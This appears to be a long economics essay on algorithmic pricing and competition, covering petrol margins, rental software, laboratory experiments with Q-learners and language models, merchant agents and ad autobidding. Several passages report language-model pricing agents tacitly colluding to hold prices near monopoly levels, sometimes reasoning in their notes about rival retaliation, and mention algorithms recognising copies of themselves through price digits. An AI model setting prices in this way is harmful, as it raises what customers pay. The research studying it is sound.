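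In a town with two stations, then, margins don't change as the adoption share goes from 0 to one half, but rise sharply as it goes from one half to 1. A provider that ran a pilot at one station would find no harm to drivers, and might well find none after repeating the pilot in a hundred towns, provided it never sold to both stations in the same town.

The stations' behaviour also fits the theory. In markets where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects competitors to match its cut immediately has little reason to make one, although drivers may like seeing stations match lower prices.

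The data do not show which software each station bought, so it is unclear whether the stations in a town were using one provider's product or several. It is also unclear why the first station in a town would adopt the software if margins stay flat until the second one does. Help from the brand's headquarters and savings on staff who would otherwise set prices by hand may partly explain it.

### Apartment rents in the United States

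The evidence from rental housing is more mixed. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied apartment buildings in fifty American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies used pricing software and when. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data had adopted the software. Two products, YieldStar and LRO, dominated the market. RealPage owned YieldStar and bought LRO in December 2017.

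Such software might raise rents in two ways. It might help a manager notice changes in demand sooner, or it might recommend rents that maximise the combined profit of all its users. When demand is strong, both would push adopters' rents above those of other buildings, so rents during a boom don't show which is happening. In a recession, the first should lead managers to cut rents quickly to fill empty apartments, while the second should keep rents up.

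During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments than similar buildings. The recession result is strong evidence that the software was useful, because tenants in those buildings paid less than they would have paid a landlord who was slower to lower rents.

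Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. Where a larger share of a neighbourhood's buildings used the same product, users of that product charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The share of buildings using the other product made no significant difference. Better tracking of demand cannot alone explain higher rents alongside more vacancies, because it should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, but differences in costs between neighbourhoods might.

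They also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, then tested whether each landlord maximises its own profit or all users of one product maximise their joint profit. Before the merger, the data favoured joint profit for both products. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. After the merger, the test for coordination across the combined company was inconclusive, which fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate.

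The researchers estimate that this coordination cost an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019 and affected about 4.2 million homes. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on that many homes comes to about $1.3 billion. They use "coordination" to mean that rents look as they would if landlords were maximising joint profit. They say they did not observe anyone coordinating, and they never saw the algorithms.

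Other estimates are much higher. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. According to a summary by a housing advocacy group, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, the council estimated that coordination cost renters $70 a month for each apartment in buildings that use the software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a reason the lower figure might be right. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords were not competing very hard for one another's tenants even without the software, and coordination raises rents less.

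It is also possible that the landlords did not collude. Sharing data through common software gives them more information about demand, which can change rents even if each landlord then acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate the effects of shared information from those of collusion. Theory also allows for an innocent explanation. In a model by Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, the software company does best by leaving the average price at the competitive level.

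The $25 and $70 figures both leave out the benefit of faster rent adjustment, so neither measures the software's market-wide effect. A full estimate would also count tenants who found an affordable apartment in 2009 because a landlord's software reacted quickly, but nobody seems to have made one. The evidence supports the claim that coordination costs renters money, but it does not yet show that renters would have been better off if the software had never existed.

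### Is the collusion real?

Several economists doubt that the laboratory results show collusion. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that prices can look collusive merely because the programs did not experiment enough. For example, a Q-learner might try a price of 1.50 early on, while its rivals are still posting low prices at random, and earn very little. It records 1.50 as a bad price and does not try it again, even after the rivals have settled at 2.05 and a cut to 1.50 would bring 0.34.

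The distinction matters for how long the harm would last, though customers pay the same either way. If poor exploration were the whole explanation, the problem ought to fade as pricing tools improve, because a seller that keeps its price high by mistake is missing profit that a competitor with better software can take. But better software will not bring the price down if the seller keeps it high because rivals would punish a cut.

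Some of the newer evidence supports the doubters. Bichler and colleagues ran seven conventional learning programs against one another in the market for identical goods. Each pair played ten million rounds, and the programs gradually explored less. One program, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Customers might have to wait a long time for those prices, however, because pairs of programs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to reach them. That is more than a year at one price change a minute, or about 1,600 years at one a day.

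Lack of exploration is a less convincing explanation for language models. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested them in a market where firms choose how much to produce and a smaller total output means a higher price. The models reached the competitive outcome against opponents that always made the most profitable reply to the latest results, but against one another they produced less and prices rose. Each model also chose close to the best investment in lowering its own costs, even while its output was far below the competitive level. A model that could not optimise should have done badly at both.

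The models' own notes support the same conclusion. In the set-up of Bichler and colleagues that kept prices high, models often wrote that a profitable price cut could lead the rival to lower its prices later, and they sometimes rejected the cut for that reason. This is the calculation that gave 0.54 above. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect what drives a model's choice, so the models' behaviour is better evidence than their notes.

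It is also unclear whether high prices would survive outside a simplified experiment with two identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They first confirmed that it could find the right price in simple cases to within 5%. Then they varied the sellers one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
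|---|---|
| Two that both value long-run profit | 22% |
| Two that both want profit now | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The first two rows differ only in the objective. A model told to earn as much as possible immediately will undercut its competitors, which benefits customers. A model told to "maximise long-run profit" holds its price, so customers pay more, even though this is probably the more responsible instruction for a single firm.

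In the rest of the table, most differences between sellers weakened the effect, and having five sellers nearly eliminated it. But three sellers reached higher prices than two, and many local markets have no more than three. A difference in model size barely changed the price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee, who mixed models from four companies, also found that variety did not reliably lower prices.

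Real markets are also more complicated than any of these experiments, with stock to clear, new products, and customers who do not compare every price. Bichler and colleagues list such complications among the limits of their work. German petrol stations faced many of them, and margins still rose once every local station had the software. The experiments can show what pricing algorithms do, which the petrol data cannot, but they omit most features of a real market. The two kinds of evidence make each other more believable, though there are still no field data on a comparable scale for language models.

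If collusion is as fragile as Keppo and colleagues suggest, customers are partly protected when sellers differ in how far ahead they look, how good their data is and how old their programs are. A provider removes many of those differences if it sells every seller in a town the same tool, with the same default objective and the same data.

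## When competitors use the same provider

Competitors often share a supplier without harming anyone. Two bakeries that buy flour from the same mill still set their own bread prices. But a provider whose AI model sets those prices for both bakeries could weaken competition in three ways. It earns more if both bakeries buy, so it may design the model to work well for both at once. It may use one bakery's sales figures to advise the other. And because both bakeries use copies of the same model, the copies may make the same choices.

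Any of these could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents where neighbouring buildings used the same software, but they need different remedies. For example, a ban on sharing clients' data would not affect two copies of a model that each have access only to their own client's records.

### What a developer gains by selling to both rivals

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2018 that if much of an industry set prices with a single algorithm, this could create "the ability and incentive to increase prices". In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) finds that the algorithm's developer often would not want higher prices.

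His model has one developer and two rival sellers. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells *a* − *bp* + *dr* units, where *a* is the strength of demand, *b* is the number of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by 1, and *d* is the number it gains when its rival raises its price by 1. In his example, *b* is 1, *d* is 0.6, each unit costs 10 to make, and *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120.

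Without the software, the sellers cannot adjust their prices to changes in demand, so each charges a fixed 78.57. The developer's algorithm makes these adjustments. The developer announces the algorithm and a flat fee, each seller decides whether to buy, and then the sellers set their prices. A seller that declines picks the most profitable fixed price given its rival's average price.

A seller will pay at most the difference between its profit when both sellers have the software and its profit when it alone declines. The table shows how this maximum changes as the developer raises the average price that the algorithm sets, up to the monopoly level of 130.

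| Algorithm's average price | Each earns if both buy, before the fee | A seller earns if it alone declines | Most a seller would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.57 | 4,785 | 4,702 | 83 |
| 80 | 4,843 | 4,761 | 82 |
| 90 | 5,203 | 5,184 | 19 |
| 130 | 5,843 | 7,056 | nothing |

A higher average price raises the profit from buying the software, but it raises the profit from declining it even more, because a seller without the software can undercut a rival committed to high prices. The developer therefore does best to keep the average price at the level it would have reached under competition.

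It can still raise the sellers' profits by making prices rise and fall more steeply with demand. The developer's best algorithm adds 1.25 to the price for each extra unit of demand, just as a monopolist would. A seller that designed its own demand-tracking software would add only 0.71, for fear of losing customers to its rival. The developer has less to fear because its algorithm raises both sellers' prices together. Prices then range from about 54 to 104, compared with 64 to 93 if the sellers design their own software. A seller that declines the algorithm cannot exploit these swings because it doesn't know when demand is high, so only its rival's average price matters to it.

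On average, customers pay the same price and buy the same amount, but they face the highest prices when they most want the product. In this example, they lose about 43 per seller compared with a market where each seller designs its own software, while the sellers and the developer together gain about 15. The customers' loss is less than 1% of their surplus, but Harrington finds that this harm grows as the two products become more alike, because competition would otherwise tie their prices more closely to cost.

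The sellers may keep none of the gain. If the developer can set a separate fee for each market, and adopting the software costs the sellers nothing else, it will charge the full 83. Each seller then earns 4,702, the same as before the software existed, and neither can earn more by cancelling.

The result for average prices holds only if demand varies a good deal. If demand is steady, adjusting prices to follow it is worth little, and the developer sells to at most one seller. The software commits that seller to a higher price, which encourages its rival to charge more as well. With *a* fixed at 100, the seller with the software would charge about 86 and its rival about 81, so both prices would rise even though only one seller uses the software.

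Harrington also assumes that the fee does not depend on the sellers' profits and that the algorithm cannot adjust to whether the rival has bought it. A developer that took a share of profits would want monopoly prices. If the algorithm could recognise a copy of itself, the developer could design it to set the monopoly price only when both sellers had bought it, which would remove the reward for not buying. Harrington points out that forbidding such recognition may not prevent it, because algorithms could identify each other by a pattern in the last two digits of their prices.

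Harrington and Ortner extend the model to many sellers, who may override the recommended price. The developer can cut off any seller that does so, and sellers that care enough about future profits then comply. The swings grow with the adoption share. With the same values of *b* and *d* and very patient sellers, the algorithm adds 0.50 to the price per unit of demand when hardly anyone uses it, 0.71 when half the sellers do and 1.25 when they all do. Software that the sellers designed separately would add 0.50, 0.59 and 0.71. Most of the distortion therefore appears in the second half of the rollout, when an early pilot is long over. (Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over this kind of software had retained him. Nobody connected with that litigation funded the study.)

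The German petrol stations do not fit this theory well, because their average margins rose once every local station had adopted the software. One likely reason is that Harrington's algorithm responds only to demand and cost, whereas the stations' prices also responded to rivals' price cuts. The theory shows that a developer seeking licence fees need not want higher average prices, but it does not rule out that its clients' software will learn to charge higher prices.

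### What pooled data add

A provider with fifty clients in a town can usually tell sooner than any one of them whether a slow week is bad luck or a fall in demand. Customers may benefit if prices then drop sooner, as tenants did when landlords who used pricing software cut rents quickly in the recession.

Better forecasts have a less certain effect when sellers are keeping prices high through tacit collusion. Harrington describes a model by Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019) in which accurate forecasts help sellers find their most profitable joint price, but also help each seller see when undercutting the others would be most profitable. Customers lose if the sellers are patient and may gain if they are not. In O'Connor and Wilson (2022), a seller whose sales drop cannot always tell whether demand has fallen or a rival has secretly cut its price. Better data make this easier to tell, and so make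 it easier to punish a real cut. O'Connor and Wilson also find that better data could make prices rise or fall.

Clients can use the same model without pooling their data. They can also use different models trained on data from one vendor, and those models may make similar mistakes.

### Shared mistakes in pricing

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, firms suffered from sharing an algorithm's errors, but in pricing, sellers can gain from shared errors while their customers lose.

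*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two sellers of the same product who offer each customer either a standard price or a discount. Each seller has a model that predicts who would pay the standard price. If a mistaken prediction leads one seller to withhold a discount, the customer may go to the rival. But if the rival's model makes the same mistake, the customer has no cheaper offer to take.

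In one of their cases, the standard price is 3, the discounted price is 1, and costs are zero. Three quarters of customers would pay 3, and the rest would pay only 1. A customer who would pay 3 and receives both offers takes the more expensive one a tenth of the time, perhaps without comparing them. Their model gives the following results.

| The sellers' models | Each seller earns per customer | Customers willing to pay 3 who get at least one discount offer | Customers willing to pay only 1 who can buy |
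|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, right 60% of the time | 0.90 | 40% | 60% |
| Two separate models, each right 60% of the time | 0.79 | 64% | 84% |
| Two separate models, each right 70% of the time | 0.89 | 51% | 91% |

The sellers earn slightly more from one poor model that they share than from two better ones. The shared model shuts out 40% of the customers who would pay only 1, while the two better models shut out 9%. A customer whom both sellers misjudge buys nothing. Hedden and Raghavan's reply about job applicants, that someone turned down by one firm may be the next firm's first choice, does not apply here because the number of sales, unlike the number of jobs, is not fixed.

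Jo and colleagues prove that customers always do worse as the two models' errors become more alike, provided both sellers still follow their models. Whether the sellers benefit depends on how many customers compare prices. A seller offering the standard price wants its rival to do the same, whereas a seller offering the discount would rather be the only one. In the case above, the sellers would prefer separate models if more than about 42% of customers who received both offers took the more expensive one.

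Another test used American census data from California. Two simulated firms trained models on different people's records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each could use a random forest, which was more accurate, or a logistic regression, whose errors were more likely to match the other firm's. In some settings, both firms earned more with logistic regression. But they could also have settled on random forests, since neither would have gained by switching alone. The simulation therefore shows what could happen, not what real firms do. It also shows that separate training data do not guarantee independent errors.

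Copies of one model can also behave differently, as the low-price and high-price set-ups of Bichler and colleagues showed. In another of their runs, two sellers used the same Gemini model and saw each other's prices. The first received a full record of past rounds and named a single price, while the second received a summary and gave probabilities for several prices. In the last hundred rounds, the first always charged the maximum of 0.36. The second matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step. This earned the second seller 66% of the profit. Customers paid 0.356 on average, nearly the monopoly price, even though the sellers had different set-ups. This was a single run, but it is a reason to doubt that variety alone protects customers.

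### Would a mix of models protect customers?

If identical models weaken competition, rivals could use different ones. Lee tested this in the four-seller market from the pricing section, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5 nano) and DeepSeek. He set their reasoning to the minimum and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Every round, each model received the prices from the last twenty rounds and its own short notes. The sellers could not communicate.

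He ran eleven combinations: four in which every seller used the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. The share of the monopoly gain is the collusion index expressed as a percentage. Customers' surplus would be 1.02 under competition and 0.36 under monopoly. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

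| Models in the market | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price | Customers' surplus | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 0.24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 0.86 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 0.35 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 0.46 | 1 |
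| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 0.81 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 0.92 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 0.96 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 1.41 | 0.98 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs of the GPT-only markets, prices drifted to around 3, far above the monopoly price, and customers did worse on average than they would have under a monopoly. The negative figure for these markets is therefore not a sign of competition.

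Mixing models did not by itself significantly reduce collusion. The mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the market with all four models was significantly below the single-model average, and that result remained significant on only one of Lee's two statistical tests after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

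Which models were in the market seemed to matter more than how many. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices in the first thirty rounds and then largely stopped reacting, so prices tended to stay where they were. Gemini stopped at a higher price than Claude, and the other sellers in its markets often stopped there too. DeepSeek undercut more readily early on, which pulled Claude's price down as well. GPT kept adjusting to its rivals, so markets with even two GPT sellers rarely settled.

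In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek earned more from them. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the monopoly gain from Gemini's sellers to DeepSeek's. After the opening rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. DeepSeek's sellers captured 87% of the monopoly gain when they competed with Gemini's, compared with 24% when they competed with each other. A client may therefore want a different model from its rival's in order to earn more, whether or not that protects customers.

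Mixing models looks better when judged by customers' surplus than by sellers' profits. Customers' surplus averages 0.72 in the mixed markets and 0.47 in the single-model ones. But most of that gap comes from GPT, which set prices far too high when it was the only model in a market and much lower in mixed markets. Without the markets that include GPT, the averages are 0.58 and 0.53. So variety helped customers in this experiment mainly by reducing the effect of GPT's bad pricing, and a better version of GPT might remove the benefit.

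A rule requiring rivals to use different models could therefore hurt customers. In a town with four DeepSeek sellers, moving two of them to Gemini would cut customers' surplus from 0.86 to 0.57, while in a town with four Gemini sellers, moving two to DeepSeek would raise it from 0.24 to 0.57. A regulator would have to know how particular models behave together and keep checking, because companies replace their models every few months. Lee tested only one prompt and the cheapest models, and he does not expect his ranking to last.

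His main finding has some support from a different kind of market. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Ready-made agents for merchants

AI companies now publish designs that any retailer can adapt. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* introduced a blueprint and working code for an agent that serves shoppers and another that helps merchants run their stores. The merchant agent can recommend prices and promotions "based on the store's own sales history", and a person approves any change it suggests on its own initiative. NVIDIA's *Agentic Commerce* offers a retail blueprint that includes agents for "dynamic promotions".

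On that description, Anthropic's merchant agent does not pool data from competing stores. A company that charges for use of its model also lacks the direct stake in high prices that it would have if it took a share of merchants' profits. The more likely concern is that rival stores will start from the same model and pricing instructions. Merchants can customise both, and many probably will, but Lee's results give no assurance that different choices would lower prices.

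*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) recommends that software outside the model enforce limits on price changes and discounts, and that no price change take effect without approval from a person or a policy. These safeguards protect a merchant from an expensive error, but their effect on competition is harder to predict. If a person takes a day to approve each change, rivals will be slower to match a price cut, which makes cutting more worthwhile. A limit on discounts, however, restricts how far a store can undercut its rivals.

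Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* promises "More GMV per seller", a higher total value of goods sold by each merchant. Shazal and Koen suggest 50 to 100 test cases for each kind of task. In one, a merchant asks whether there is enough stock to support a 15% markdown, and a good answer prepares the markdown and adds a stock forecast. Each of their tests examines one business's agent, without a competing store's agent in the same market.

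## Ad bidding: advertisers competing through software

Pricing tools harm customers when sellers stop undercutting one another, but bidding tools can do harm by competing too hard. Advertisers need software to bid because ad auctions usually take a fraction of a second and one advertiser may enter thousands a day.

The highest bidder wins in both common types of ad auction. In a *first-price auction* it pays its own bid, and in a *second-price auction* it pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a slot is worth 1 to a shop and its strongest rival bids 0.6. Under second-price rules, the shop pays 0.6 whether it bids 0.7 or 1. If it bids below 1, it could lose a slot it would have won for less than 1, and if it bids above 1, it could pay more than the slot is worth. A shop that wants profit should therefore bid what the slot is worth. Under first-price rules it should bid just above 0.6, so it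 has to guess its rivals' bids.

*How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2023) reports that platforms such as Google, Meta and Amazon generally use second-price rules on their own sites, while auctions for space on other publishers' sites have recently moved to first-price rules.

### The autobidder's task

An *autobidder* is software that bids in ad auctions for an advertiser, who sets a goal and a spending limit. For example, an advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at an average advertising cost of $20 per sale. The platform that runs the auction often supplies the autobidder. More than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in 2023.

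In a common version of the task, the autobidder for advertiser *i* chooses bids to

maximise Σⱼ *xᵢⱼvᵢⱼ*, subject to Σⱼ *xᵢⱼpⱼ* ≤ (1/τ) Σⱼ *xᵢⱼvᵢⱼ*

Here *vᵢⱼ* is what slot *j* is worth to the advertiser, and *pⱼ* is the slot's price. *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the advertiser wins the slot and 0 otherwise. τ is the return the advertiser demands on its spending. If τ is 1, the autobidder may spend up to the total value of the slots it wins. If τ is 4, it may spend up to a quarter of that.

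The limit applies to the total, not to each slot, so a bargain on one slot lets the autobidder overpay for another. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) showed in *Autobidding with Constraints* that, under second-price rules, the autobidder does best by multiplying the value of every slot by the same number. When τ is 1 and the limit binds, that number is 1 + 1/α, where α is the extra value the autobidder could win if the advertiser let it spend 1 more. This multiplier is always above 1, so the autobidder bids more than each slot is worth.

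An advertiser that cared only about profit would not want this, but some real buyers do behave as if they had a limit on their average return. *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the minimum price on Google's ad exchange. A significant group of buyers bid less when the minimum rose, which standard theory gives them no reason to do. A limit on average return would explain this, because a buyer that pays more for some slots has less room to overpay for others.

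### A slot that goes to the wrong advertiser

Suppose two advertisers, A and B, compete for two slots under second-price rules. Each has an autobidder that may spend up to the total value of the slots it wins.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot X** | 1 | 0 |
| **Slot Y** | 0.1 | 1 |

The best allocation gives X to A and Y to B, for a total value of 2. B has no use for X, so A's autobidder wins a value of 1 for free, which leaves it room to overpay for Y. If B bids 1 for Y, A's autobidder can multiply its values by 11, bidding 11 for X and 1.1 for Y, and win Y at B's bid of 1. A then has slots worth 1.1 and has spent 1, which is within its limit. B cannot win Y back, because it would have to pay 1.1 for a slot worth 1. Neither autobidder can do better by changing its own bids, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the total value is only 1.1.

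The same market has a better equilibrium. If B's autobidder bids 2 for Y, A cannot afford to outbid it. If A's autobidder then bids 0.1 for Y, B wins Y and pays 0.1.

| | A takes Y | B keeps Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 1.1 | 2 |
| A's profit | 0.1 | 1 |
| B's profit | 0 | 0.9 |
| Platform's income | 1 | 0.1 |

A's autobidder scores better when it takes Y, because it wins a value of 1.1 instead of 1. But A has paid 1 for a slot worth 0.1, so its profit drops from 1 to 0.1. A's owner would not see this in a report on "value won". If both advertisers had asked for profit, their software would have bid what each slot was worth, and B would have won Y for 0.1. The waste in this example therefore comes from the objective, which the software pursues correctly.

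The platform earns ten times as much in the wasteful equilibrium, so a platform that judged its autobidders by its own income would see no problem. This does not show that any platform steers its autobidders towards such results.

### How much value can be lost

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that, under second-price rules, the advertisers in any equilibrium win at least half the value that the best allocation would give them, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. In the example it is 2/1.1, or about 1.8, and it approaches 2 as Y's value to A shrinks towards zero.

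The proof is short when τ is 1 and no advertiser has a separate budget. When a slot goes to the wrong advertiser, the advertiser that should have won it bid at least what the slot was worth to it, because its multiplier is at least 1. The winner paid at least that bid. Total payments are therefore at least the value that the misplaced slots would have had with the right advertisers. But the spending limits keep total payments no higher than the total value won. So the misplaced slots would have been worth at most that total, and the best possible total is at most twice the actual one.

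Later work has found few ways to improve on 2 under second-price rules. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) studies a market where one seller can fill several places on a page. A seller with one very valuable product can take all *K* places, although a rival's products would be worth far more in the other *K* − 1. The paper puts the ratio at (2*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 1.5 with two places, 1.9 with ten, and approaches 2 as *K* grows. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with a better guarantee than 2 is computationally intractable in general, so a platform may be unable to guide the autobidders to a better equilibrium like the one in the right-hand column above.

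First-price rules can prevent the loss in the example. A would have to pay its own bid for X as well, so multiplying its values by 11 would cost it 11 for X alone. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) cites a proof that first-price auctions lose no value when every bidder has only a return limit. This protection requires A to use one multiplier for both slots. If A could bid almost nothing for X and 1 for Y, it could take Y from B again. The guarantee also drops to about 46% of the best total when some bidders seek value and others seek profit.

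The loss can exceed one half if advertisers choose their settings strategically. An advertiser might, for instance, give its autobidder a false return target in order to win cheaper slots. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, found that the guarantee of one half survives in equilibria without randomised choices if advertisers can set budgets. If they can set only a return target or a value per click, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. (With budgets, these guarantees count an advertiser's value only up to what it is able to pay.)

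The software also has to estimate what a slot is worth. Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues show in *Autobidding with Interdependent Values* that first-price and second-price auctions can both perform badly when bidders' estimates are noisy and correlated, as estimates from a shared provider could well be.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses are probably smaller. Rawat simulated two or four advertisers whose software spread a fixed budget over a thousand auctions at a time. He compared software that maximised value with software that maximised profit. With four value-maximisers, the advertiser that valued a slot most won it only 37% to 75% of the time, depending on the other settings. Yet the choice of objective changed the price of anarchy by only about 0.02 on average. This may be partly because his measure of value ignored anything an advertiser won beyond its budget.

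### When higher bids are only a transfer

The objective made a much larger difference to the platform's income in Rawat's simulation. Platforms earned more from value-maximisers than from profit-maximisers by about two thirds of the average income, and the gap was wider with four advertisers than with two. An economist might reply that society loses nothing, because the platform gains every dollar the advertisers lose.

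The reply is correct if higher bids only transfer money. Suppose an ad slot is worth 1 to one shop and 0.8 to another, and the second shop's autobidder raises its bid from 0.8 to 0.95. The first shop still wins the slot but pays the platform 0.15 more. The shops have reason to complain to their provider, but the total value to everyone, including the platform, is unchanged.

The reply is wrong about slots X and Y. The payment of 1 for Y is a transfer, but B would have put the slot to better use, and nobody receives the missing 0.9. The reply also fails if shops respond to the race by hiring people to produce more ads, since those people could have done other work, or if shops raise their prices and some customers stop buying.

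Whether dearer advertising raises prices is disputed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in 2020 that it would expect firms to pass the cost on to their customers. Varian (2022), in *Advertising Costs and Product Prices*, describes a merchant who responds to dearer advertising by buying less of it. If advertising brings in more shoppers but does not change how they respond to prices, the merchant's best price stays the same. (Varian was Google's chief economist.)

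Bergemann and colleagues found another way that the sale of ads can raise prices. In their model, each firm sells both on a platform and directly, for example through its own website. The platform's users can see the direct price, so a firm cannot charge them more than it charges direct customers. If the firm raises its direct price, it loses some direct customers but can charge more on the platform.

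In an ordinary ad auction, higher bids from rivals offset part of this gain. When a firm raises its direct price, its product becomes a worse alternative for the platform's users. Rivals could then charge those users more, so they bid more for the slot. Under a *managed campaign*, the platform charges each firm a fixed fee and chooses which product and price each user sees. It also matches price cuts by other firms. Raising the direct price no longer leads rivals to bid more, so firms raise it further.

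The table applies their equations to two firms with no production costs. Customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the customers use the platform.

| How the platform sells ads | Direct price | Direct customers who buy | Average surplus of a direct customer | Average surplus of a platform user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 | – |
| Auction | 0.59 | 41% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
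| Managed campaign | 0.73 | 27% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The direct customers who stop buying would have paid more than the product cost to make, so the lost sales are a net loss rather than a transfer. That loss falls on people who may never see the ads. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that moving from auctions to managed campaigns raises the direct price by more than the extra advertising cost per potential customer. The platform does bring a benefit in the model, because it always matches its users with the product they like best.

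The model assumes the platform knows exactly what each user would pay. Campaign software from Google and Meta works with much less information, though it does choose which products to show to whom. Neither this model nor Varian's measures autobidding's effect on actual prices.

### Agencies that hold bids down

Software that bids for several rivals can also reduce what they pay. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives an example with one ad slot and second-price rules. Three advertisers want to bid 4, 3 and 1. If they use separate agencies, the first wins and pays 3. If the first two share an agency, it can withhold the bid of 3, and the price falls to 1. The second advertiser would have lost anyway, so it is no worse off.

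The effect can spread to advertisers outside the agency when a page has several slots. Search engines have often used a *generalised second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second-best, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) gives an example in which five advertisers, who value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, compete for four slots that bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. An independent advertiser bids the amount at which it would be equally happy to keep its slot or to move up one and pay its own bid for each click.

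The platform earns 96 when all five bid independently. The other columns below show the results of the same rule when an agency lowers its clients' bids as far as it can without changing anyone's slot. The table omits the top bid because it does not affect what anyone pays.

| Bid per click | All independent | Agency bids for first and second | Agency bids for first, second and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
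| Second advertiser | 3.15 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Third advertiser | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Fourth advertiser | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Fifth advertiser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Platform's income** | **96** | **79** | **67** |

In the last column, the agency cuts the fourth advertiser's bid from 1.60 to 1.00, which does not change what that advertiser pays. The third advertiser is not a client, but its slot is now cheaper, so it has less reason to move up and lowers its bid to 2.00. The agency can then lower the second advertiser's bid too. Every advertiser keeps the same slot, so the missing 29 is a transfer from the platform to the advertisers. Decarolis and colleagues show that in other cases an agency's bids can also put ads in the wrong order. Competition between agencies may not solve the problem, because their bids can become unstable.

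There is evidence that this happens in practice. Decarolis and Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017, when seven agency networks handled most of the bidding for large American advertisers. A sudden rise in a keyword's popularity could affect both its price and which agencies bid on it, so instead of simply comparing keywords, they used changes in agency ownership, including 21 acquisitions. A merger between two large agencies affects many keywords at once, and conditions in any one small market are unlikely to have caused it.

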